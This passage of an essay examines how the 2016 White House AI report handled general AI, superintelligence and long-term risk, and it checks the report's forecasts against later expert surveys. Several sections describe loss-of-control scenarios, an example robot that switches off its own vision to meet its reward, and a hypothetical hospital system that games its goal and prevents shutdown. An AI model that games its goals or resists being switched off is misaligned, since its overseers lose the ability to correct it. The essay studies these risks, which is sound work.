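# Superintelligence and Long-Term Risk in the 2016 White House Report on Artificial Intelligence

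## The report, its authors and the terms of the debate

On 12 October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a National Science and Technology Council survey of AI and what the federal government should do about it. Most of its 48 pages deal with technology already in use or close to it, such as self-driving cars, drones and the risk-scoring software that some judges consult at sentencing. On pages 7 and 8, the council's Committee on Technology considered the possibility that machines might one day become far more intelligent than people and escape human control. It judged that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It held that the government should adopt almost the same policies over the near-to-medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

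The committee probably discussed superintelligence partly because of what it called "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders". Those leaders had access to the president. Obama told *Wired* in the same month as the report that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", a remark quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. There was also a practical reason. The administration had just told a new interagency group to watch for milestones in AI, which is hard to do without some view of where those milestones lead.

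### Who wrote it

The White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, manages the council and led the work on AI. A new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which the administration chartered in May 2016, drafted the report. The subcommittee's co-chairs were Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Felten later wrote essays on the singularity. Twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, had seats on the subcommittee, as did seven offices of the president's staff.

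The higher-level Committee on Technology reviewed and concurred with the text. The judgment on superintelligence was issued in that committee's name, so it is the position of an interagency body, not of Felten or any other single official. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser and the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the covering letter.

Five public workshops preceded the drafting of the report. They took place in Seattle, Washington, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York between 24 May and 7 July 2016, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety and control. Its co-host, Carnegie Mellon University (2016), illustrated the topic on the event's web page with an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night, which gives a fair idea of the level of the discussion. The New York workshop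 considered only the next five to ten years. OSTP also ran a public consultation. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed safety and control among eleven topics but did not mention general AI. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September.

### The terms

Much of the report's vocabulary depends on the distinction between narrow and general intelligence. Felten had already made this distinction in May, when he announced the workshops in a post that Robohub reprinted as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He wrote that the AI of the day could do only specific tasks and "isn't anything like the general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit".

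The National Science and Technology Council used the term "Narrow AI" for AI that addresses a specific application area, such as strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles or image recognition. In a footnote, the Council explained that Narrow AI is a collection of separate problems rather than a single technique. Because each problem seemed to need its own methods, nobody had managed to generalize one narrow solution to work everywhere.

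General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is "a notional future AI system" that behaves with apparent intelligence "at least as advanced as a person" across "the full range of cognitive tasks". The definition concerns behaviour, so it leaves aside whether such a machine would be conscious or think the way people do. It also demands breadth, so a program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else falls far short.

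The committee wrote of "super-intelligent General AI" but never defined "super-intelligent", beyond speaking of computers that become more intelligent than humans. The usual definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Because General AI only has to match a person, someone could consistently expect it but doubt superintelligence.

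An intelligence explosion, which the committee also called the "singularity", is one proposed route from General AI to superintelligence. In the committee's account, people have a sufficiently intelligent AI develop a more intelligent system, then use that system to create one more intelligent still, and so on, until "machines quickly race far ahead of humans in intelligence". The phrase "long-term concerns" refers to the possibility that machines would then be beyond human understanding or control, perhaps while controlling many critical systems, and that humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee contrasted this with a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of intelligent systems designed to operate safely as helpers and teammates.

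### From Good to Musk

The intelligence explosion argument was half a century old by 2016. The statistician Irving John Good gave talks on machine intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and developed them into a paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

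Good found it curious that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction, and wrote that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The White House committee also mentioned science fiction, but only to note that the frightening scenario had long been a subject for it. Good did not oppose building the machine. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and Good guessed that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

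Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought the word "singularity" into the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he quoted Good's passage and linked it to the word. He traced the term to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who seems to have meant ordinary technical progress that keeps speeding up. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of superhuman intellect, and the committee meant the word in this sense when it treated the two terms as equivalent.

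Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the debate to a wide public. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that a machine much more capable than its makers might pursue goals they had not intended, and that they might be unable to correct it, so the problem of control had to be solved in advance. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Prominent AI researchers signed it, as did Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk's own warnings were starker, and by the spring of 2016 reporters treated them as background to anything the government did about AI. FedScoop's *White House studying benefits and risks of AI*, a news report on the May announcement, mentioned recent public talk of an "apocalyptic threat" alongside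 the planned workshops and named Musk as the most famous person to have suggested that AI might endanger humanity's existence.

People who followed the subject made the same connection. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* (2016), one reader wondered whether some big news story had prompted the sudden official interest. A reply listed Bostrom's bestseller, a series of articles on the website Wait But Why, the Future of Life Institute and the open letter. It wrongly called Musk the institute's founder; he was a donor. The reply is weak evidence of what motivated anyone in the White House, but it shows what an interested outsider thought had changed in two years.

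The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible or a distraction from the technology's nearer benefits and moral dilemmas. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

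Etzioni then opened the first White House workshop. Conn (2016) reports in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, that Etzioni argued there was ample time to deal with general AI later and that current effort should go to matters like jobs and privacy. When an audience member pressed him, he acknowledged that more complex software would bring more unexpected behaviour. Conn thought his view set the tone for the rest of that day. The drafters had therefore heard the case for putting near-term problems first from the opening session onwards, and some consultation responses made it too.

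### Where the subject appears

A reader could easily miss the topic. It first comes up in the covering letter, where Holdren and Smith judged it "very unlikely" that within 20 years machines would show broadly applicable intelligence equal to or beyond that of humans. Neither the letter nor the four-page executive summary that follows uses the terms "General AI" or "superintelligence".

The main discussion, on pages 7 and 8, takes up five paragraphs and two long footnotes, between a description of Narrow AI and a primer on machine learning. The committee named none of the people in the debate there, though Musk is presumably among the "influential industry leaders" it mentioned. The reference list includes neither Good's paper nor Bostrom's book, but it does include a survey of expert opinion that Bostrom co-wrote.

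That survey appears in the report's second discussion of General AI, on pages 23 and 24, which covers how to monitor and forecast progress. The drafters had asked researchers how a government could recognise that General AI was approaching, and they recorded the answers there. The report mentions General AI once more on page 25, in a passage on research funding, where it states that leading researchers were optimistic about continued progress but saw "no clear path toward General AI".

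Pages 32 to 34, on safety and control, are relevant to the subject even though neither term appears in them. They concern systems that work in the laboratory and then meet situations nobody planned for. The drafters quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper whose running example is a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. This robot is not superintelligent, but by the committee's reasoning on page 8, working on dangers of this size prepares a government for larger ones.

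The report ends with a conclusion and a list of 23 recommendations, neither of which mentions General AI or superintelligence. A few recommendations come close to the subject. Recommendations 10 to 12 call for the subcommittee, the government and industry to keep track of AI "milestones", without specifying what these lead to. Recommendation 13 calls for federal money for basic and long-term AI research, and recommendation 19 for progress towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". An official who read only the summary and the recommendations would not have learned that the committee had considered superintelligence and reached a view on it.

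### The argument on pages 7 and 8

The committee did not number its steps, but its reasoning comes apart into four claims.

1. General AI is far off. The committee concurred with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades".
2. An intelligence explosion is uncertain. The main text presents the explosion as something that "some predict" and that could happen "in principle". The doubt is in a footnote: explosive growth of this kind may be unlikely or even impossible, and machine intelligence might instead go on rising gradually after it has passed the human level.
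3. Policy is nearly the same either way. The measures the federal government should take if the fears are justified are "almost exactly the same" as those it should take if they are not. This is the same-policies claim. It covers federal policy only, and only in the near-to-medium term, a period the committee did not define.
4. Present risks are the best training ground. To build the capacity to deal with "longer-term speculative risks", the government should attack the less extreme ones already visible in security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This is the capacity claim, and the research funding is as much a part of it as the work on present risks.

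The forecast and the doubt about an explosion both affect how worried a policymaker should be. But the committee meant the same-policies claim to hold even for a policymaker who is very worried. According to that claim, what the government should do in the next few years would hardly change even if the fears were justified. The capacity claim outlines those actions.

The report qualifies this argument in two ways. It says that people who work with AI in government and business should give "appropriate consideration" to the long-term social and ethical questions raised by advances in AI, as well as to the technical ones. It also says that prudence calls for "some attention" to the possibility that harmful superintelligence might someday arrive, but that this possibility should not be the main driver of public policy.

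## The forecast that general AI was at least decades away

The forecast is the only one of the committee's four claims that can be checked by waiting, and half of the waiting period has now passed. The National Science and Technology Council addressed timing in four places, with a different degree of confidence in each.

| Place | Statement | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Covering letter | Broad machine intelligence at or above the human level is "very unlikely" in the next 20 years | A small chance before October 2036 |
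| Page 7 | General AI will not arrive "for at least decades" | No chance before about 2036 |
| Footnote 14, attached to page 7 | Expert opinion ranges "from 2030 to centuries from now" | Some experts expect it within 14 years |
| Page 23 | Half of the researchers in a survey gave General AI at least a 50 percent chance by 2040 | Roughly even odds within 24 years |

No two of these forecasts strictly contradict each other. Someone could think General AI very unlikely before October 2036 and still give it even odds of arriving by the end of 2040, as long as they expected nearly all of that probability to fall in the four years between. That would be an odd belief about a technology that, as the drafters noted, researchers saw no clear path to building.

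The sentence on page 7 makes the strongest claim of the four. "Decades" means at least two, so its earliest date is about the same as the letter's, but Holdren and Smith hedged and the committee did not. The footnote to that sentence, however, puts the early end of expert opinion at 2030, less than two decades after the report. Perhaps the committee had different people in mind, since it attributed the consensus to "the private-sector expert community" and the footnote covers experts in general. But it cited no poll, company or named person for the private-sector view, so a reader cannot check it. The closest it came to evidence was the survey on page 23, which points to an earlier date.

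### The chasm

The committee expected a long wait for General AI mainly because "a broad chasm" seemed to separate it from Narrow AI. People had tried for decades to reach General AI by extending narrow systems, but had made little headway. The committee's explanation, in footnote 12, was that each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods.

If that is right, advances in Narrow AI do not accumulate into General AI. A better chess program or a better translator, for example, would not bring a machine that can do everything any closer. So the committee could expect computers to overtake people at more and more tasks and still think General AI was far off.

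The argument is reasonable as a description of AI in 2016 but weaker as a forecast, because it concerns only the methods that people had at the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes goals that need only "grind", meaning enough hard work and money, from goals that need an idea nobody has had yet. People can estimate fairly well when they will reach the first kind. The paper's example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had then been open for a century and a half, and nobody could sensibly name a date for its solution. If General AI was waiting on a new idea, the committee had good reason to distrust anyone who promised it by 2030, and about as much reason to distrust anyone who ruled it out before 2036.

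The committee's reason in footnote 12 for thinking the chasm wide is also outdated. The leading models of 2026 are single systems that translate, write software and prove theorems, using largely the same method for all three. That comes close to one of the milestones that researchers had suggested to the drafters as a sign of General AI approaching, though it doesn't prove that the chasm has closed.

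### Simon's chess forecast

The committee's other reason was AI researchers' record of promising too much. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The committee added in footnote 14 that early predictions about machine translation were also "wildly optimistic."

The report concludes from this history that AI experts tend to expect advances too soon, and that success at one task is little evidence of success at others. Chess illustrates the second point because IBM's Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess when it beat the world champion in 1997, a fact the footnote omits. Even if Simon had been right about the date, a chess victory would not have been a sign of general intelligence.

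The lesson about optimism is less secure, because by the report's own account the experts' most recent mistake was to expect too little progress. The drafters wrote on page 6 that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had "surprised AI experts". In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

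Experts as a group were not always optimistic in earlier decades either. In a 1972 poll by the British researcher Donald Michie, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Those who chose fifty years or more outnumbered those who chose twenty or less by more than two to one. At a 2006 conference to mark fifty years of AI, 50 of the 123 people who answered a similar question said it would take more than fifty years, and another 50 said "never". *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, compared individual predictions from before and after 2000 and found that both groups placed human-level AI about equally far ahead. Six predictions from before 1980 do seem unusually optimistic. Simon's example comes from that early period and is probably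 better evidence about the 1950s than about the people the committee was consulting.

### The survey on page 23

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) conducted the survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by polling four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought these would put some people off. Instead they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then choose the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of such a machine existing, or tick a box marked "never".

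The table gives the median years for each group. The last column, explained below, estimates the chance each group's answers imply for 2036.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
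| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The overall response rate was 31 percent. The largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, had chosen to attend a conference on general AI, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that the field should return to that goal. Their answers make the overall median earlier. The committee would have had stronger evidence if it had quoted the most-cited authors, who gave even odds of general AI by 2050.

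The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in the survey and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and found no sign of this skew in the three answers they got, but three answers are too few to settle much.

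The committee's summary of the survey is roughly accurate. It wrote that half the respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance of human-level General AI by 2040, which matches the overall median. Müller and Bostrom left the seven people who answered "never" at that level out of the median, and including them might make it slightly later. The committee also wrote that 80 percent of respondents believed human-level General AI would eventually arrive, a figure Müller and Bostrom do not give. The drafters may have derived it from the 16.5 percent who answered "never" for a 90 percent probability, or from the 17.8 percent who thought no research method would ever contribute to creating such AI, though neither question is quite the same as whether it will ever arrive.

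The White House committee left out the survey result most relevant to long-term risk. Müller and Bostrom asked how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run, and respondents on average gave a 31 percent probability to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Among the most-cited authors, the average was 21 percent. The committee did report that most respondents expected General AI to surpass people eventually. The median respondent gave a 75 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human-level AI, and the median among the most-cited authors was 50 percent.

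### What the survey implies for 2036

The letter's deadline of 2036 falls between the survey's 10 percent year and its 50 percent year, so one can make a rough estimate by drawing a straight line between them. The line starts at 10 percent in 2022 and climbs 40 percentage points over 18 years. By 2036 it has run for 14 of those years:

10 + 40 × (14 ÷ 18) ≈ 41 percent

For the most-cited authors, the line is flatter, running from 2024 to 2050, and the same calculation gives about 28 percent. The letter gives no figure for "very unlikely", but few people would use those words for a chance above one in four.

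This method is crude. The median 10 percent year and the median 50 percent year may come from different respondents, so 41 percent may be nobody's actual opinion. A straight line also spreads the probability evenly over the 18 years, and a respondent who put more of it in the last few years would give a lower figure for 2036. Strictly, a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040 imply only that the figure for 2036 is between 10 and 50 percent. But a figure near 10 would mean putting almost 40 points into the last four years, which is the odd belief described earlier.

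The definitions don't match exactly either. A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person could still lack the breadth that General AI requires, so General AI might come later. On the other hand, "most human professions" includes plumbing and nursing, which also need a capable body, and that might make the survey's milestone the later one. It is hard to know which difference matters more. The committee treated the two milestones as the same when it described the survey as being about "human-level General AI". If they are the same, the committee's best evidence about expert opinion did not support the covering letter.

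The White House report could fairly have said that the survey was too small and lopsided to trust. It did call the predictions "highly uncertain" and recommended repeating such surveys often enough to see how opinion changed. But uncertainty about a survey that leans towards 2040 is a reason for considering a wide range of dates, not for confidently predicting that general AI is "at least decades" away.

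### Two reviews of past forecasts

In footnote 45, the drafters warned that AI might be difficult to forecast. As evidence, they cited two reviews of old predictions, one of which they misreported.

The White House report stated that, of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, "most" had General AI arriving in the next 20 years. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that "over a third" of the predictions, well short of a majority, fell 15 to 25 years ahead. The counts are in an earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33, for a total of 34 out of 95, or 36 percent. Its abstract described predictions of about this length as "the most common", and a hurried drafter could easily have turned that into "most".

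The footnote still seems wrong even if the drafters meant to count every prediction of 20 years or less, including the very short ones. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the same collection, without the duplicates and some doubtful entries. The median of the remaining 65 predictions was about 30 years ahead.

The review had a worse problem, though it does not affect the footnote. Armstrong and Sotala had concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In May 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake. A column recording how someone had arrived at a prediction, for example by relying on expert authority, was apparently mistaken for one recording whether the person was an expert. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong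 then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field. Among AI researchers, 27 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 23 percent fell more than 75 years ahead. Among those working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54 percent fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The tendency to predict general AI in about twenty years was therefore strongest among the people working on it, and experts probably differed from one another more than the original paper suggested.

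The other review came from the Tauri Group, a consultancy that had checked old technology forecasts for the Defense Department. The drafters reported its 2012 finding that forecasts of more than ten years were "rarely better than coin-flips". In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), the same analyst, Mullins, examined 423 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from farming to spaceflight, and found them more accurate than uninformed guesses. Forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than those of ten.

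Both results are hard to interpret because it isn't obvious what a coin flip means when the question is a date. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. By that rule, a 2016 prediction that General AI would arrive in 2036 would succeed if it came between 2030 and 2042. How often a random guess would succeed depends on the range of years it is drawn from. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2018 study, was not persuaded by the Tauri team's baselines. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that past exercises teach us little, partly because forecasters rarely stated how confident they were.

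If the drafters were right to compare technology forecasts more than ten years out to coin-flips, the comparison also applies to their own forecast of "very unlikely in the next 20 years". The committee used the poor record of forecasters to discount early dates but did not apply the same discount to its own late one. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a paper from the same programme of work, found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from their own data that people should be much less certain about any date for AI.

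### How expert forecasts have moved

For several years after 2016, larger surveys made the committee's forecast look more cautious than the Müller and Bostrom figures had. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years, by the early 2060s. A 2022 survey of 738 researchers, listed in *Timeline of AI timelines*, gave nearly the same date, 2059.

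In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A straight line between the two new dates gives a 28 percent chance by 2036, the same as for the most-cited authors a decade earlier, but for what looks like a harder milestone. Because the forecast shifted by 13 years in about one year, it is a poor basis for confidence in any particular date, including 2047.

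The most recent large exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys the same group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and experienced forecasters about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The institute counts a commercial system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting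 tournaments, expected it in 2047.

Multiplying the two answers (80 percent of 25 percent) gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, and a lower chance by October 2036. This is the strongest support for the covering letter in any of the surveys. An outcome with that chance could fairly be called "unlikely," and perhaps "very unlikely." But the institute's test requires much more than matching a person. A machine that matched an average worker in every office job would fail it, even though the machine would be General AI on a natural reading of the committee's definition.

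Individual forecasts can differ greatly from the panel's. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that the median year for AGI given by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 a month later. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports slightly shorter timelines than before. Part of that update concerns a narrower milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Dates for that milestone are not comparable with dates for General AI, because the coding system might still be unable to do much of what other workers do.

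### Ten years into the forecast

Measured progress has recently been faster than the panel expected. METR, which tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

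AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than a year later, in September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The panel had plainly expected a longer wait, although the early solution does not make its forecast wrong.

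The committee could have answered that both results came from particular fields, software and mathematics, and that its drafters had warned in footnote 14 against inferring breadth from success at one task. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better test of breadth. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The index covers only work that people can do at a computer and deliver as files, so it samples part of the range of cognitive tasks. Even so, a rise of that size in 13 months, on a mixture of jobs, is hard to reconcile with the idea that each application needs its own method.

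The best public model still falls short of a professional on the remaining 59 percent of these projects, which is good evidence that General AI had not arrived by December 2026. The covering letter's forecast has therefore held for its first ten years, and the 2030 date at the early end of footnote 14 could still prove correct.

The next ten years may not settle whether the forecast was right. The committee required General AI to be "at least as advanced as a person" without specifying which person, and a system could match a typical adult at every cognitive task several years before it matched the best specialist at each. People could then disagree in 2036 about whether General AI had arrived. If it plainly arrives before October 2036, the unqualified statement on page 7 will have been wrong. The letter will look bad but will not strictly have been refuted, since very unlikely things sometimes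 happen. If General AI doesn't arrive by then, that alone will not show that the letter was right to call it "very unlikely", because even if the true chance had been 30 percent, 20 years without it would still have been the most probable outcome.

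## The intelligence explosion and loss of control

General AI would only have to match human ability, and several more things would have to happen before machines were beyond human control. The National Science and Technology Council's committee described them in two short paragraphs on page 8 and put its doubts in a footnote.

### The scenario on page 8

An intelligence explosion is only the first step in what the committee called a "dystopian vision". The machines would also have to exceed humanity's ability to understand or control them. Even then, the committee expected havoc only if computers "could exert control over many critical systems". A machine could outthink everyone and still do limited damage if it weren't connected to anything important. The committee named human extinction as the worst outcome but didn't explain why the machines would do harm.

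In footnote 15, the committee called an explosion "far from certain" and suggested gradual growth past the human level instead, but it cited no one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh published similar doubts in 2016. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of his objections was that believers in an explosion tend to treat the human level as a critical threshold without explaining why it is special. In the committee's gradual scenario, machines pass that level without any change of pace.

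Even if machines surpass the human level gradually, people could still lose the ability to understand or control them. This would take longer, and the extra time matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that bigger jumps between one AI model and the next would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. He also expects rapid self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research. So if the committee was right to doubt an intelligence explosion, people can expect more warning, but they would still have to work out how to control the machines.

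### Helpers and teammates

The "more positive view" of AI systems as safe helpers and teammates is an outcome that researchers hoped for, including those who worried about the dystopian vision, so the two views are not competing forecasts. I. J. Good, who expected an intelligence explosion, also wanted the machine to be docile. Whether AI becomes a good teammate depends on whether anyone knows how to make it one, and the committee's description of the positive view doesn't address that. It also leaves out how intelligent these helpers would be. People can check the work of an assistant that is about as clever as they are, but it is much less obvious how they would check the work of one that is far cleverer.

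The danger described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could arise without a machine becoming conscious, resenting its makers and rebelling, as happens in many science fiction stories. The committee's mention of science fiction may therefore also bring to mind the wrong danger. Suppose a hospital tells a very capable system to make its waiting list as short as possible. The system could help doctors treat patients faster or make the list harder to join, and either would meet the goal as written. A more capable system would find more of these shortcuts, including some that nobody had thought to forbid. Stopping people from switching it off would also serve the goal, because a machine that is off can't shorten the list.

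The hospital could correct the goal, as people do with faulty software now, as long as its staff could recognize the fault and still had the power to intervene. The danger Bostrom describes begins when people can't do both, whether or not the machine has feelings.

### Felten's series on the singularity

Ed Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the report. In January 2018, after leaving government and returning to Princeton, he published four posts about the singularity on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He called himself "a Singularity skeptic" and said he was trying out ideas for an essay. His views in the posts go well beyond footnote 15 and aren't evidence of what the committee thought.

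The first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, uses the word in its mathematical sense, in which a quantity has a singularity when its growth rate goes to infinity. Machine intelligence would have to grow faster than any exponential to reach one, and Felten wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows that fast. He added that even faster-than-exponential growth need not produce a singularity.

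Felten was comparing laws of growth, and an example shows how much they differ. Suppose machine intelligence, *I*, is measured on a numerical scale and grows at a rate that depends only on its current value. In each case below, *I* starts at 2 and the constant is 0.1 per year.

- **Growth proportional to *I*.** The speed of growth is 0.1 × *I*, so *I* always grows at the same percentage rate. This is exponential growth, and *I* doubles about every 6.9 years.
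- **Growth proportional to log *I*.** The speed is 0.1 × log *I*, using the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same fixed amount each time a number doubles, so a much more intelligent machine is only slightly better at making progress. After a long time *T*, intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.
- **Growth proportional to *I* squared.** The speed is 0.1 × *I*², so doubling *I* makes it grow four times as fast. The first doubling takes 2.5 years, the second 1.25 years and the third about seven and a half months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into five years.

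| Years | Proportional to log *I* | Proportional to *I* | Proportional to *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 4.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | infinite |
| 50 | 9.7 | 297 | – |
| 100 | 23.5 | 44,053 | – |

Felten was probably right that no real machine will follow the last column all the way, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes one will. Ord also points out that AI improves in steps, because a developer has to build one system before it can help with the next. If each step takes at least some minimum time, intelligence can never become infinite by a fixed date, however large the steps are.

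But growth can be explosive without becoming infinite. If improvement under the squared law happens once a year instead of continuously, *I* reaches only 8.2 after five years but about 1.1 million after ten. Growth that fast would still concern a policymaker worried about losing control, even though it is finite.

### Has anything grown faster than exponentially?

Felten began his second post by saying he had "ruled out" faster-than-exponential growth. The first post had not gone that far, and Paul Christiano had already challenged its main evidence in the comments. Christiano was an AI safety researcher and a co-author of the "Concrete Problems" paper that the White House drafters had quoted. He agreed that economic output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but wrote that over a longer period almost every measure of human output had grown super-exponentially. Population growth rose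 from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and eventually 1 percent, which cut the doubling time from about 70,000 years to about 70.

Christiano accepted that growth rates could not rise forever. He asked whether technology had already reached its limits or whether there was still room for growth of 10 or even 100 percent a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

The historical record supports him on the main point. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its own size, which is the squared law in the table.

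The same history also shows that such growth can end. A well-known 1960 paper extended the trend and projected an infinite human population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad (2024) uses this as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Christiano's examples are therefore good evidence that super-exponential growth can happen and last a long time, but they don't show that machine intelligence will grow that way.

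### Chess ratings and diminishing returns

Felten's better argument, in the second post, *Singularity Skepticism 2*, concerns diminishing returns. He used chess as his example. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent of the points when they play. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing power had grown exponentially, and so, according to Felten, had the performance of the algorithms.

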